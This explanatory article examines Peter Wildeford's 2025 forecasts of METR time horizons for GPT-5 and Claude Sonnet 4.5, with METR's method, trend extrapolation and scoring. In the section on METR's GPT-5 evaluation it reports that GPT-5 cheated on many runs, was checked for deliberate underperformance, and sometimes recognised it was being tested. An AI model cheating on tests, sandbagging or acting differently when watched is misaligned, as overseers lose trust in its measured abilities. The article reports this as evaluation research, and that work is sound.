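# Peter Wildeford's 2025 forecasts of METR time horizons for GPT-5 and later models

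## What METR's time horizon measures

In 2025 the forecaster Peter Wildeford published predictions of new AI models' time horizons. A model's time horizon is a measure based on the length of the software tasks it can complete. METR (Model Evaluation and Threat Research), a nonprofit that tests what AI models can do unaided, produces the measurements. For OpenAI's GPT-5, the best documented case, Wildeford predicted a time horizon of 2 hours 54 minutes, and METR measured 2 hours 17 minutes.

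Wildeford writes the newsletter The Power Law and has worked at the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, a think tank. AI Digest asked people to predict where AI would stand at the end of 2025, and Wildeford came 14th among 421 entrants, according to Epoch AI, a research group that helped analyse the answers. None of the questions concerned the time horizon. The closest was about RE-Bench, a set of machine learning problems that METR also built, and even the median entrant forecast that well, predicting 1.1 against an eventual score of 1.13. The ranking is decent evidence of Wildeford's judgement about AI progress in general, but only indirect evidence about the time horizon forecasts.

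### From human working time to a score

Most benchmarks report the share of questions a model gets right. Once models get nearly all of them right, researchers write a harder benchmark, and its scores can't be compared with the old ones. METR instead chose a scale based on how long a task takes a person. David Rein, a METR researcher, said in the AXRP interview *David Rein on METR Time Horizons* that the group wanted a single axis on which to place models many years apart.

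Kwa, West and colleagues introduced the measure in March 2025 in *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks*, using a suite of 170 tasks, mostly from software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity. One of the shortest, picking out the shell script from four file names, takes a person about three seconds. Finding and fixing a bug in the input files of a molecular dynamics simulation takes nine minutes. One of the longest, speeding up a tool for testing trading strategies by writing custom code for a graphics chip, takes eight hours.

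METR first needs a human time for each task. For most tasks that last a minute or more, it pays outside professionals, with about five years' experience on average, to work in the same environment as the AI, and offers bonuses for finishing and for beating other people's times. It has done this for fewer than half of the tasks that last eight hours or more. The time for a task is the geometric mean of the successful attempts. If one engineer needs 30 minutes and another needs two hours, the geometric mean is 60 minutes (the square root of 30 × 120), while the ordinary average is 75. Rein explained that METR uses the geometric mean because some people take many times longer than others, and it did not want one slow attempt to dominate the figure. He granted that a competent person's failure is a sign of difficulty, but thought that using failed attempts properly would take more attempts per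 task. For 21 tasks, the researchers had no human time and estimated one.

Next, a model attempts the same tasks, about eight times each in the 2025 paper. It runs inside a scaffold, a program that lets it issue commands and read the results. Code then marks each attempt as a success or a failure. If a task produces a graded score, METR sets the pass mark at human level. Reviewers also look for runs that passed by exploiting a flaw in the scoring and re-score them where necessary, according to METR's current results page, *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*.

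Success is common on short tasks and rare on long ones. METR summarises the pattern with a logistic curve, the S-shaped curve that statisticians use for yes-or-no outcomes, with the logarithm of human time as the input:

$$p_{\text{success}} = \sigma\big(\beta\,(\log h - \log t)\big), \qquad \sigma(x) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-x}}$$

Here $t$ is the human time for the task, and $\sigma$ converts any number into a probability between 0 and 1. The fitting procedure finds the values of $h$ and $\beta$ that best match the recorded successes and failures. Each task in a large family of similar tasks gets less weight, so that the family does not dominate the fit. The number $\beta$ sets how steeply the probability of success falls as tasks get longer. When $t$ equals $h$, the bracket is zero and $\sigma(0)$ is one half, so $h$ is the 50% time horizon, the task length in human expert time at which the model's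 chance of success on the fitted curve is 50%.

Suppose the fit for a hypothetical model gives $h$ = 120 minutes and $\beta$ = 0.6, using base-2 logarithms, so that each increase of 1 in the logarithm means task length doubles.

| Human time for the task | $\log_2 h - \log_2 t$ | Predicted success |
|---|---|---|
| 15 minutes | 3 | 86% |
| 30 minutes | 2 | 77% |
| 1 hour | 1 | 65% |
| 2 hours | 0 | 50% |
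| 4 hours | −1 | 35% |
| 8 hours | −2 | 23% |

The curve is shallow, so this model, with its two-hour horizon, still fails about a third of one-hour tasks and completes nearly a quarter of eight-hour ones. Its 80% time horizon, the task length at which the curve crosses 80%, is only 24 minutes, a fifth of its 50% horizon. Kwa and colleagues found that real models' 80% horizons are also roughly a fifth of their 50% horizons. Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet, for example, had an 80% horizon of 15 minutes and a 50% horizon of 59 minutes.

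### Not the time an AI can work alone

A time horizon of two hours refers to how long tasks take a human, not how long an AI can work by itself before it breaks down. In a January 2026 note on the limits of the measure, METR described the horizon as the amount of serial human labour that a model can replace with a 50% success rate, and pointed out that models are usually much faster than people on the tasks they solve. A model might finish a two-hour task in twenty minutes, or work on it all night and fail, but the calculation counts only whether it succeeded.

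Two hours of human work doesn't always count as a two-hour task. METR regards a thousand separate one-hour mathematics problems as a one-hour task done a thousand times, since many people could share them out. The people who set the times also start each task without prior context, like a new hire or a freelancer. When Kwa and colleagues gave contractors real issues from METR's own code, the contractors took 5 to 18 times as long as the staff who maintained it. A task that takes an outsider two hours could therefore take someone who knows the project as little as seven minutes.

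The score also depends on the type of task. In its January note, METR put horizons for visual computer use 40 to 100 times lower than those for software, partly because models perceive screens poorly. So a claim that a model "can do two-hour tasks" means it has a 50% chance of completing two-hour software tasks that are tidy, self-contained and automatically checkable. According to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), MIT Technology Review considered METR's plot of these scores often misinterpreted because of the complexity of its measures. Most of these limits don't affect checking Wildeford's forecasts, because he was predicting METR's number, not how models would perform outside its task suite.

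### Seven months or four

The measure appealed to forecasters because it had grown at a regular rate. Kwa and colleagues plotted each leading model's horizon against its release date and fitted a straight line to the logarithm of the horizon, which assumes exponential growth. The horizon rose from about two seconds for GPT-2 in 2019 to just under an hour for Claude 3.7 Sonnet in early 2025, doubling every 212 days, or about seven months (95% confidence interval: 171 to 249 days).

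The newest models were already above that line. For the 2024 models alone, the doubling time on the same tasks was 104 days. Kwa and colleagues had much less confidence in this recent trend because only six models fell in 2024 and early 2025. They also gave a plausible reason why the faster growth might not last: developers had begun to train models specifically to carry out long sequences of actions, and the early gains from that could have been the easy ones. On balance, though, they thought such training was more likely to speed growth up. METR also wrote in *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (2025), the post that accompanied the paper, that recent trends might predict the future better than data from before 2024.

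The models of 2025 mostly bore this out. In August the researcher ryan_greenblatt (2025), in *My AGI timeline updates from GPT-5 (and 2025 so far)*, put the doubling time at around 135 days for 2025, against 185 for 2024 and 210 historically. METR (2026) later calculated 109 days for the period since the start of 2024, using its original suite, and 89 days with the enlarged suite that replaced it. "Four months" is therefore a round number for a set of estimates that do not agree very well, and they disagree mainly because each depends on a handful of models. (Newsroom America attaches the four months to METR's original plot. The headline figure there was seven.)

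It seems fairly safe to say that there was some acceleration. Epoch AI looked for it in four measures of AI progress, including METR's, and found strong evidence in three. The acceleration seemed to start with reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before answering. These models brought a one-off jump and then improved two to three times as fast as other models.

The choice of growth rate matters more the further ahead a forecast reaches. Over a year, a seven-month doubling time multiplies the horizon by 3.3 and a four-month doubling time by 8. Over four months, the factors are about 1.5 and 2, a difference that could easily fall within the error of a single measurement.

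### How precise a single score is

The error in METR's time horizon estimates is large. METR's original estimate for OpenAI's o3, released in April 2025, was 94 minutes, with a 95% interval from 48 to 165 minutes. According to METR's January 2026 note, intervals have historically spanned a factor of about two in each direction.

METR calculates the interval by bootstrapping, which estimates how much the horizon would change if the data had come out a little differently. A program randomly samples task families from the existing suite, then tasks within them, then individual runs, with some items repeated and others missing. It then refits the curve to this sample. After 10,000 rounds, the middle 95% of the resulting horizons form the interval.

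The estimate varies a lot because the time a task takes a person is an imperfect guide to how hard it is for a model. METR reports that on tasks that take a person between 90 minutes and three hours, GPT-5 succeeded every time on about a third, failed every time on another third, and had mixed results on the rest. It is largely luck whether the suite contains more of the tasks the model always solves or more of those it never solves, and running the model again would not help much. Only adding more tasks would, and long ones are expensive to build and to time. The original suite had just 14 tasks that took eight hours or more.

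METR's confidence intervals leave out some sources of error. The bootstrap treats the human times as exact, but Nguyen and Fithian (2026) report in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* that people typically made about four attempts at each task in the enlarged suite, and that 29% of the times are an expert's value. In *Robustness check of METR’s time horizon trend*, the pseudonymous analyst ErnestScribbler (2026) carried the uncertainty in human times through the whole calculation and found that the intervals widened by 14%, which is tolerable. A systematic error would be worse. If the human times were all off in the same direction, by as much as people typically differ from one another, every horizon would shift by a factor of 2.3.

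Nguyen and Fithian also question whether a task's difficulty for an AI rises linearly with the logarithm of the time it takes humans. Their fit is nearly flat between 2 and 30 minutes, so a model whose horizon rises from 3 minutes to 30 has improved much less than one whose horizon rises from 30 minutes to 5 hours. The fit is close to linear elsewhere, which is reassuring for forecasts about the leading models of late 2025, whose horizons were well beyond half an hour.

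The intervals have since widened, because once a model solves most of the long tasks, few remain to help estimate the task length at which its success rate would fall to 50%. For example, *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (Cotra, 2026) gives Claude Opus 4.6 an estimate of about 12 hours, with an interval from 5.3 to 66 hours. METR's November 2026 update, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), included much longer tasks.

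Comparisons between models are somewhat more reliable than the scores themselves, because METR tests all the models on the same tasks. If two models had measured horizons of 60 and 120 minutes, a harder set of tasks might have given 40 and 80 instead, but the second model's horizon would still be twice the first's. These errors only partly cancel out, because different tasks are hard for different models. Kwa and colleagues found an average correlation of 0.73 between models' success rates across tasks, and of 0.40 after adjusting for task length. METR therefore describes the error on comparisons as only "a bit smaller", and sees little point in caring whether a model is 10% or 20% ahead of the previous best.

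The same cancellation keeps the doubling time stable. In ErnestScribbler's re-analysis, it changed by less than 10% under every variation, while the individual horizons shifted far more. METR's January note lists the slope of the long-run trend among the numbers that mattered most, in contrast to the exact horizon of any particular model. Wildeford was forecasting the horizons of particular models, which are less certain. His method helped somewhat, because a forecast that extrapolates from one model's measured horizon carries over any chance error in the task suite, and part of that error recurs in the next model's result if METR scores it on the same tasks.

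## How Wildeford turned the trend into forecasts

Wildeford's published forecasts give more detail about results than about method. Wildeford's August 2025 newsletter post, *GPT-5*, describes all forecasting as finding past trendlines and continuing them. A footnote attributes the figure of 2 hours 54 minutes to "my model" but doesn't explain the model. A post from April 2025 discusses METR's trend in connection with the arrival of artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning roughly AI that can do most intellectual work as well as people can. Extending the trend to AGI takes the same arithmetic as extending it to the next model.

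### Extending the line

If the horizon doubles at a steady rate, a forecast needs an anchor (a model with a known release date and measured horizon) and a doubling time:

$$H(t) = H_0 \times 2^{(t-t_0)/D}$$

Here $H_0$ is the anchor's horizon, $t_0$ its release date, $t$ the new model's release date and $D$ the doubling time. OpenAI released o3 on 16 April 2025 and GPT-5 on 7 August, 113 days later. tdo (2025), in *tdko's Shortform*, listed o3's horizon as 1 hour 32 minutes when METR published GPT-5's score. The forecast for GPT-5 is 92 × 2^(113/122), or about 2 hours 55 minutes, with a four-month doubling time (about 122 days), and about 2 hours 13 minutes with a seven-month doubling time (212 days).

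Wildeford doesn't state in his post which model he started from or what doubling time he used, so any account of his method is a reconstruction. The calculation with a four-month doubling time comes within a minute of his forecast. Another possible starting point is Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which had a 59-minute horizon and came out 164 days before GPT-5. With the 104-day doubling time that Kwa and colleagues found for the 2024 models, that gives 2 hours 56 minutes, which is nearly as close.

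His 90% range, 1.4 to 4.4 hours, also doesn't fit the formula well. It extends exactly 1.5 hours on each side of the forecast. Errors in the anchor or the doubling time multiply the result, so a range computed from them would normally extend further above the forecast than below it. He may have set the range by judgement, or the model may have contained something else.

The forecasts depend at least as much on the anchor as on the growth rate. The table below adds Grok 4, which xAI released on 9 July 2025 and which held the record before GPT-5.

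| Anchor | Measured horizon | Days before GPT-5 | Four-month doubling | Seven-month doubling |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 59 minutes | 164 | 2h 30m | 1h 41m |
| o3 | 92 minutes | 113 | 2h 55m | 2h 13m |
| Grok 4 | 110 minutes | 29 | 2h 10m | 2h 01m |

Starting from o3 gives the highest forecasts because o3 scored well for its release date. Doubling every four months from Claude 3.7 Sonnet would have put o3 at 79 minutes, and the same growth from o3 would have put Grok 4 at almost two and a half hours. If the starting value is 20% too high, the forecast is also 20% too high. METR's interval for o3 runs from 48 to 165 minutes, and applying the same growth to each end gives forecasts for GPT-5 from an hour and a half to more than five hours. Fitting a line through many models makes the forecast less dependent on any one of them, but the slope then depends largely on how many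 old models the forecaster includes.

### From a horizon to a date for AGI

A forecast of AGI runs the formula backwards. The forecaster chooses a horizon $H_{\text{AGI}}$ that would count as AGI and solves for the time it takes to get there:

$$T = D \times \log_2\left(\frac{H_{\text{AGI}}}{H_0}\right)$$

If the threshold is a month of work, about 167 hours, and the anchor is Claude 3.7 Sonnet, reaching it takes 7.4 doublings. That is about four years and four months if the horizon doubles every seven months, or two and a half years if it doubles every four. Requiring 80% reliability instead of 50% adds another 2.3 doublings, or 9 to 16 months, because 80% horizons are about a fifth as long.

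Wildeford published *Forecaster reacts: METR's bombshell paper about AI acceleration* in The Power Law in April. The best evidence about its model's inputs is indirect. In *AGI Timelines Model (METR)*, whymath published an interactive app that draws on the post and METR's paper. The app's inputs are a starting task length, the task length required for AGI, a doubling time, an acceleration and a "shift", which presumably moves the curve earlier or later. Users can take the starting length from a menu of models that includes o3 and GPT-4o. Because users choose the values, the app doesn't show which ones Wildeford chose. Readers who discussed the post that April quoted a caveat from it but none of its inputs. His starting horizon, doubling time, acceleration, AGI threshold and required reliability therefore remain unconfirmed.

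Of the app's inputs, acceleration can have the most dramatic effect. The physicist titotal (2025), in *A deep critique of AI 2027’s bad timeline models*, worked through an example from AI 2027, a widely read scenario of fast AI progress whose authors also published a forecasting model. In one version of that model, each doubling takes 10% less time than the one before. If the first takes $D$ months and each later one shrinks by a fraction $\alpha$, then $n$ doublings take

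$$T_n = D \times \frac{1-(1-\alpha)^n}{\alpha}$$

The total never exceeds $D/\alpha$, however large $n$ becomes. With a first doubling of 4.5 months and $\alpha$ = 0.1, the horizon becomes infinite after 45 months, regardless of the starting horizon or the threshold. A Reddit user tried a starting horizon of 15 nanoseconds instead of 15 minutes, and the full model still gave a median date of 2035 for superhuman coders.

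Wildeford commented under this critique on 20 June 2025. He wrote that he had recently made a forecast from the METR paper with a median of 2030, meaning an even chance of arrival by then, and a probability of less than 10% for 2027. He thought far fewer of titotal's criticisms applied to it, but conceded that it understated the uncertainty about the type of curve. He most likely meant the April post, though the comment doesn't name it.

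### Objections to extending the line

That concession matters because there was little evidence for any particular curve. One commenter on the critique counted 11 data points in METR's plot. titotal drew six curves that arguably fit the history, if there was a plausible excuse for ignoring some of the points. Their forecasts for superhuman coders ranged from less than a year away to never. *METR’s data can’t distinguish between trajectories*, a later statistical re-analysis, also found that several curve shapes fit the data. Its plain exponential fit gave a doubling time of about 4.3 months.

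This objection is much stronger against a predicted date for AGI than against a forecast for the next model. Curves that fit the same past data usually stay close together for a few months and separate over years. To predict GPT-5's time horizon, Wildeford needed a good starting point and a roughly correct slope, and it made little difference whether the trend would change in 2028.

Data since then have mostly matched forecasts that extended the trend line, and have been closer to those that used a steep one. METR (2026) estimated that horizons grew about sixfold in the nine months after the paper, which implies a doubling every three and a half months. One of titotal's six curves levelled off at 10 hours, a ceiling titotal described as arbitrary, and Claude Opus 4.6 passed it in early 2026 on METR's central estimate. *Reactions to METR task length paper are insane*, which had attacked the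 use of METR's plot to justify AGI before 2030, now carries a note from its author saying "It looks like I was wrong!"

Although growth was steady, forecasters still misjudged its rate. Cotra predicted in January 2026 that the best horizon at the end of the year would be about 24 hours, slightly above the long-run trend, but by March she considered her software forecasts much too conservative. In *Recent AI progress wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, Todd (2026) said the same of his own "continuation of trend" figures from March 2025. *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (Kokotajlo, Lifland and Halstead, 2026) reported that Kokotajlo had cut his estimate of the current doubling time from 5.5 months to 4, and that Lifland had cut his to 4.5.

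In 2025 there was a decent reason to distrust the steep slope. If Nguyen and Fithian are right that tasks barely get harder as their length increases from 2 to 30 minutes, then small improvements in ability would have lengthened horizons a lot in 2024, when most leading models were in that range. That would explain some of the fast growth but not all of it, because growth stayed fast after horizons passed half an hour.

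Other objections concern the tasks. Transformer's *Against the METR graph* points out that about 34% of the tasks in HCAST, the collection that supplies most of METR's suite, have public solutions, which models have probably seen in training. It is unclear how many of those tasks METR used for the graph. Marcus, in *The latest AI scaling graph*, praised much of the technical work but ridiculed people who concluded from it that AI would soon handle most messy cognitive tasks longer than an hour. *Interpreting the METR time horizons post* also stresses the gap between what METR measured and real work.

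These objections mostly don't affect forecasts of METR's own number, since public solutions that inflate o3's score probably inflate GPT-5's too. The gap between METR's tasks and messy work is a problem for forecasting AGI, and how large a problem depends on whether the gap stays constant. If horizons on messy work were always a tenth of METR's figures, the delay would be 3.3 doublings, or between one and two years. If they grow more slowly than METR's figures, the delay grows without limit. In the comments on *Interpreting the METR time horizons post*, one reader argued that AGI within a few years would be much more plausible if AI could do even self-contained, month-long tasks of the kind a smart intern might finish. That seems right, though it supports a higher probability rather than a particular date.

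Wildeford himself raised the broadest objection. In his April post, he guessed that software skills "overestimate total progress on AGI" because they are easier to train. Automated tests can check code quickly, so a model can practise and improve quickly, while much real work is messy and gives little feedback. In August he added that formal tests favour tasks that can be checked this way, so they may make models look stronger than they are.

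nojs (2025), in *Forecaster reacts*, a discussion thread about the post, replied that this misses why forecasters care about software. Coding ability matters because it speeds up AI research, and faster research could then improve everything else. The reply is a good one, provided that coding is what holds research back. Second Thoughts' *A Project Is Not a Bundle of Tasks* gives a reason for doubt: whole projects also depend on diffuse, high-level skills that nobody writes on a to-do list.

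By late 2026 there was evidence for both sides. Redwood Research's *AIs can now often do massive easy-to-verify SWE tasks* describes AIs completing software tasks that would take people months or years, but with a gap between easy-to-check work and other work, much as Wildeford's caveat would suggest. In *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) cite a METR estimate that Anthropic was making AI progress about twice as fast as its historical rate, with perhaps 80% of the current acceleration due to AI, the effect nojs had in mind.

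### A fast trend and a median of 2033

In the August post, Wildeford gave 2033 as his median date for AGI. He thought GPT-5 was right on trend, so he saw no reason to move the date in either direction. He took it as evidence against the idea that companies could make extremely rapid progress by scaling up reinforcement learning (training by trial and reward), because GPT-5 should then have been a leap.

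A median of 2033 looks late for someone whose forecast is consistent with a four-month doubling time. If GPT-5's horizon of a little over two hours doubled every four months until the middle of 2033, it would exceed 15,000 working years. Even a seven-month doubling time would give about 14 working years. So Wildeford can't have reached 2033 by extending the four-month trend to any sensible threshold. He must have expected growth to slow, or expected general ability to arrive well after long software horizons, or assigned a substantial probability to the trend breaking.

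His caveat about software suggests that the second of these was at least part of it. It may also explain why he gave 2030 in June and 2033 in August. The 2030 date was probably the output of a model built on METR's data, and 2033 was his overall view, though neither statement settles this. He might have changed his mind in between, but in August he wrote that progress was moving exactly as fast as he had thought before, which suggests he had not just added three years to his forecast.

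Other forecasters also combined fast horizon growth with later dates. In the same month, ryan_greenblatt put the current doubling time at around 135 days but thought 80% reliability on month-long software tasks was about four years away. At that rate, GPT-5's 80% horizon of 25 minutes would grow to a month in a little over three years.

The choice of threshold can change the forecast even more. For AI 2027's superhuman coder, one forecaster required a horizon of a month and a half and another required ten years. The longer horizon is 80 times the shorter one, a difference of 6.3 doublings, which moves the date by two years at the four-month rate and by more than three and a half years at the seven-month rate. In *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead (2026) later doubted that any finite horizon would correspond to full automation of coding and turned to other measures,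 such as how much AI speeds up engineers at AI companies.

Forecast dates have since moved earlier. In November 2026, Lifland and colleagues all expected an AI that outperforms the best human AI researchers to arrive in 2027, unless companies or governments deliberately slow down. That milestone is narrower than AGI, so their forecast doesn't refute a 2033 median for AGI. But if both dates are right, AI would take another six years to match humans at the rest of intellectual work.

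## The GPT-5 forecast and METR's result

Wildeford gave both his forecast and METR's result in the same newsletter footnote. His forecast was 2 hours 54 minutes (90% range of 1.4 to 4.4 hours), and METR's result was 2 hours 17 minutes (interval of roughly 1 to 4.5 hours). He judged that the two matched "well within the margin of sampling error".

Wildeford published his forecast after METR's result. OpenAI's *GPT-5 System Card* (2025), the safety report released with the model on 7 August 2025, included METR's estimate. Wildeford announced his post on Bluesky the next day. No earlier dated version of the forecast has turned up on X, on Bluesky or in the newsletter, so readers have to take his word that he made it before the result appeared.

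Zvi Mowshowitz's *GPT-5s Are Alive* (2025), a review of the launch, quotes a short post in which Wildeford reacted to METR's result and gave his prediction as 2 hours 48 minutes (2.8 hours). The difference from the 2.9-hour figure may be only rounding. He might also have run the model with two release dates, since six days would account for the gap at a four-month doubling time. Neither figure looks chosen in hindsight, because he would then probably have picked one closer to 2 hours 17 minutes.

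In *Should we update against seeing relatively fast AI progress in 2025* (2025), written when he expected GPT-5 within three weeks, Ryan Greenblatt gave a median forecast of 2.75 hours for its time horizon. He took o3's horizon of 1.5 hours, applied one four-month doubling to get 3 hours, and rounded down. He rounded down because of early reports about GPT-5, the steepness of the trend, weaker than expected results from Anthropic's Claude Opus 4, and a suspicion that METR's suite gives misleadingly low numbers at long horizons.

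Greenblatt's first version had a median of 3.5 hours because he mistakenly thought o3's horizon was 2 hours, which was half an hour too long. Correcting the mistake lowered his median by 45 minutes, to 2.75 hours. He seems to have made the correction before GPT-5's release, since a reader who quoted the 2.75-hour figure was still guessing at the benchmark scores OpenAI would announce.

The agreement between the two forecasts makes Wildeford's account more believable, because a forecaster could easily have arrived at 2.8 or 2.9 hours before the result came out. But it doesn't independently confirm either forecast if he also started from o3 and doubled every four months.

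### How METR evaluated GPT-5

METR assessed whether GPT-5 could cause a catastrophe by acting autonomously, using the time horizon as one input. According to OpenAI, the work took three weeks and covered the reasoning version, gpt-5-thinking. METR concluded that the model was unlikely to speed up AI researchers more than tenfold, strategically mislead them about its abilities, or copy itself and survive outside human control. According to Mowshowitz's summary, METR would start to worry at a time horizon of around 40 hours at 50% reliability, or 8 hours at 80%. The difference between a horizon of 2 hours 17 minutes and one of 2 hours 54 minutes therefore hardly mattered to the assessment.

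METR used the method from its March paper. According to METR's report on GPT-5.1-Codex-Max, a later OpenAI model, the 170-task suite consists of 90 tasks from HCAST, the RE-Bench problems, and a set of very short software tasks that help measure older models. Several decisions about how to run and score these tasks can change the result by as much as the error in Wildeford's forecast.

One decision is how to score runs in which the model cheats. In its *Progress Report* (2025) for June to August, METR wrote that an automated review of GPT-5's reasoning had detected many cases of cheating. Counting cheating runs as successes instead of failures would have raised GPT-5.1-Codex-Max's time horizon from 2 hours 42 minutes to 3 hours 50 minutes.

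METR also checked whether GPT-5 was underperforming on purpose. A monitor built on another OpenAI model reviewed 789 runs and found no clear evidence that it was. But people who read GPT-5's reasoning found that it sometimes recognised that it was being tested, and in one run it correctly named the METR task it was working on.

METR also has to decide how many tokens (the chunks of text that a model reads and writes) to allow for each attempt. GPT-5's success rate jumped at the end of its runs, which METR took as a possible sign that a larger budget would have helped. The later report suggests another explanation, which is that the program running the model reminds it to submit an answer when its tokens are nearly gone. METR gave GPT-5.1-Codex-Max 32 million tokens per attempt, its highest budget up to then, and saw only modest gains beyond 5 million. A larger budget therefore probably wouldn't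 have helped GPT-5 much.

Faulty tasks may have lowered GPT-5's measured time horizon. METR calls a failure spurious when a flaw in the task causes it, such as ambiguous instructions or a need for tools the model lacks. A commenter on Greenblatt's post who had read METR's GPT-5 report gave the horizon without spurious failures as 2 hours 41 minutes. In the later report, METR dropped seven problematic tasks and found that GPT-5's horizon rose by about 28%. That works out to 2 hours 55 minutes, one minute above Wildeford's forecast.

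It would be wrong to score the forecast against that figure. METR calls the procedure "highly biased", because its reviewers looked for faults only in failed runs, so they could only push the horizon up. Not all of the failures were spurious, either. METR found at least seven tasks that GPT-5 never solved and where it was confident that the model simply wasn't able to. Wildeford was predicting the number METR would publish, and METR published 2 hours 17 minutes. (METR has since re-scored GPT-5 on its enlarged suite, but nobody could have been forecasting that in August 2025.)

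### Scoring the forecast

The central forecast was 27% too high. That is about a third of a doubling, or six weeks of progress if time horizons double every four months. The table compares this forecast with Greenblatt's and with simple rules available at the time.

| Forecast for GPT-5 | Horizon | Error | Error in doublings |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wildeford, newsletter | 2h 54m | 27% too high | 0.34 |
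| Wildeford, short post | 2h 48m | 23% too high | 0.29 |
| Greenblatt | 2h 45m | 20% too high | 0.27 |
| Four-month doubling from Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 2h 30m | 9% too high | 0.13 |
| Seven-month doubling from o3 | 2h 13m | 3% too low | 0.04 |
| Same as Grok 4 | 1h 50m | 20% too low | 0.32 |
| Seven-month doubling from Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 1h 41m | 26% too low | 0.44 |
| Same as o3 | 1h 32m | 33% too low | 0.57 |

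An error of a third of a doubling is respectable given how noisy the measurements are, but it doesn't show much skill, because a forecast of no progress beyond Grok 4 would have been slightly closer than the newsletter figure.

The seven-month curve from o3 missed GPT-5's result by only four minutes, but from Claude 3.7 Sonnet, the four-month rate did much better than the seven-month one. o3's score was high for its release date, so a forecast that started there needed less growth to reach GPT-5's. One result isn't enough to tell whether a forecast's accuracy came from its growth rate or its starting point.

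The 90% range was easy to hit. Its lower end, 84 minutes, was below the 92 minutes METR had already measured for o3, so the range would have contained the result even if GPT-5 had only matched o3. To exceed the upper end, GPT-5 would have needed a horizon nearly three times o3's, which implies a doubling time of less than two and a half months. Even if the range had been harder to hit, one correct forecast would be weak evidence that the forecaster is reliable. A forecaster whose 90% ranges contain the result 90% of the time is only 1.8 times as likely to be right on a single forecast as one whose ranges contain it half the time.

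Wildeford's appeal to sampling error has a similar weakness. METR's interval for GPT-5, from 65 minutes to four and a half hours, contains his forecast, but it also contains o3's score and every other figure in the table. Because GPT-5 and o3 were tested on the same tasks, the errors in their scores are "highly correlated", as METR put it, so Wildeford could probably have defended a narrower range.

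Wildeford's range did exclude a jump far above trend. Greenblatt had said that a horizon of more than 6 hours, two doublings beyond o3, would be a sign of such a jump, which he thought plausible but unlikely. He added that the difference between 2 and 3 hours is "legitimately hard to measure". Wildeford's forecast is best judged as a prediction that GPT-5 would improve at an ordinary pace, and that prediction was correct.

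### What Wildeford concluded from GPT-5

Besides METR's score, Wildeford cited other benchmarks as evidence that GPT-5 was on trend. GPT-5 scored below Claude Opus 4.1 on SWE-bench Verified, a test of fixing real software problems. It matched the best Google and xAI models on PhD-level science questions and scored below Grok 4 on the ARC-AGI puzzles. It improved in line with the trend on FrontierMath, a set of advanced mathematics problems. In October, Wildeford also called the idea that GPT-5 had proven the end of scaling "false".

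METR's 80% time horizon rose from 20 minutes for o3 to about 26 for GPT-5, a smaller proportional gain than at 50%. Mowshowitz found this curious, since OpenAI had stressed reliability and fewer made-up facts. The difference is small enough to be noise, but Wildeford forecast only the 50% figure, so his "on trend" applies only to that.

When OpenAI showed o3 in December 2024, its results were far beyond what people expected, and some observers thought reasoning models might start improving very quickly. Wildeford saw o3's slow public rollout as a first sign of barriers to such rapid gains from reinforcement learning, and the lack of a leap in GPT-5 as the second.

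Wildeford wrote that GPT-5 "rules out" this possibility, which is too strong, because GPT-5 may not have been a serious attempt at a leap. He guessed from its speed that OpenAI had built it on something smaller than GPT-4.5, and he expected the computing power for a model ten times larger only at the end of the year. Mowshowitz warned against treating GPT-5 as the best OpenAI could do, and quoted its chief executive, Sam Altman, saying that the company could release "much, much smarter models". If OpenAI wanted a cheap product for hundreds of millions of people, the absence of a leap is weaker evidence about what reinforcement learning can do.

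Greenblatt reached a similar view on broader evidence. Before GPT-5 came out, he had noted that Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Claude Opus 4 were below what one would expect from fast scaling, and that xAI's large increase in training had produced smaller gains than he might have expected. After the release, he wrote that full automation of AI research within three years looked about half as likely as before. He cut his probability of it happening by the start of 2029 from about 25% to 15%, and by the start of 2033 from 50% to 45%. He also expected horizons to double about every 170 days over the following two years, but they have so far doubled faster.

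Wildeford left his median date for AGI at 2033. His reaction differed from Greenblatt's mainly because they had expected different things. Greenblatt had thought it quite plausible that horizons would reach 8 hours by August. If Wildeford split the 10% outside his range evenly between higher and lower values, he had given only about 5% to anything above 4.4 hours, so he had little to revise when no leap occurred.

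A reader of the newsletter objected that even an on-trend result should reduce the uncertainty around the mean date for AGI, while leaving the mean itself unchanged. The mean is normally later than the median because a few very late dates pull it up. Less uncertainty brings the two closer together, so if the mean stays fixed, the median moves later. Suppose the median wait for AGI is 8 years and the mean is 11, on a log-normal curve (a skewed distribution with a long tail of late dates). Narrowing the spread by an eighth would then push the median to about 8.6 years. One unsurprising model would narrow it much less, and the reader granted that the effect might be very small.

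The objection depends on the mean not changing, but it can change. If most of the doubt is about the rate of progress, the wait for AGI is a fixed amount of progress divided by that rate, and the median wait corresponds to the median rate. An on-trend result makes very fast and very slow rates less likely. If the median rate stays the same, the median date does too, but the mean moves earlier because the slowest rates had produced the latest dates. On that view, Wildeford could reasonably keep 2033, but he should have become more confident in it. He gave no range for the AGI date, so his post doesn't show whether he did.

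## Claude 4.5, later models and the milestone dates

On 7 October 2025, Wildeford posted a forecast that METR would estimate Claude 4.5's time horizon at 2 to 4 hours. The only large Claude 4.5 model then available was Claude Sonnet 4.5, which Anthropic had released on 29 September. METR's estimate was 1 hour 53 minutes, seven minutes below the range. Only a copy of the post on a mirror site has been found, not the original or a longer version.

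Unlike the GPT-5 forecast, this one seems to have appeared before the result. The ID of METR's announcement on X corresponds to 9 October, two days after Wildeford's post. METR's results page dates the Sonnet 4.5 score to 30 September, a week before the post, but the page's dates don't reliably show when METR published. It dates GPT-5's score to 6 August, the day before OpenAI released the model.

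### A narrow miss

The seven-minute difference is trivial, since METR gives little weight to differences of 10% or 20%. The midpoint of the range, 3 hours, is more informative. It was 59% above METR's estimate, an error of two-thirds of a doubling, which is about twice the error of the GPT-5 forecast.

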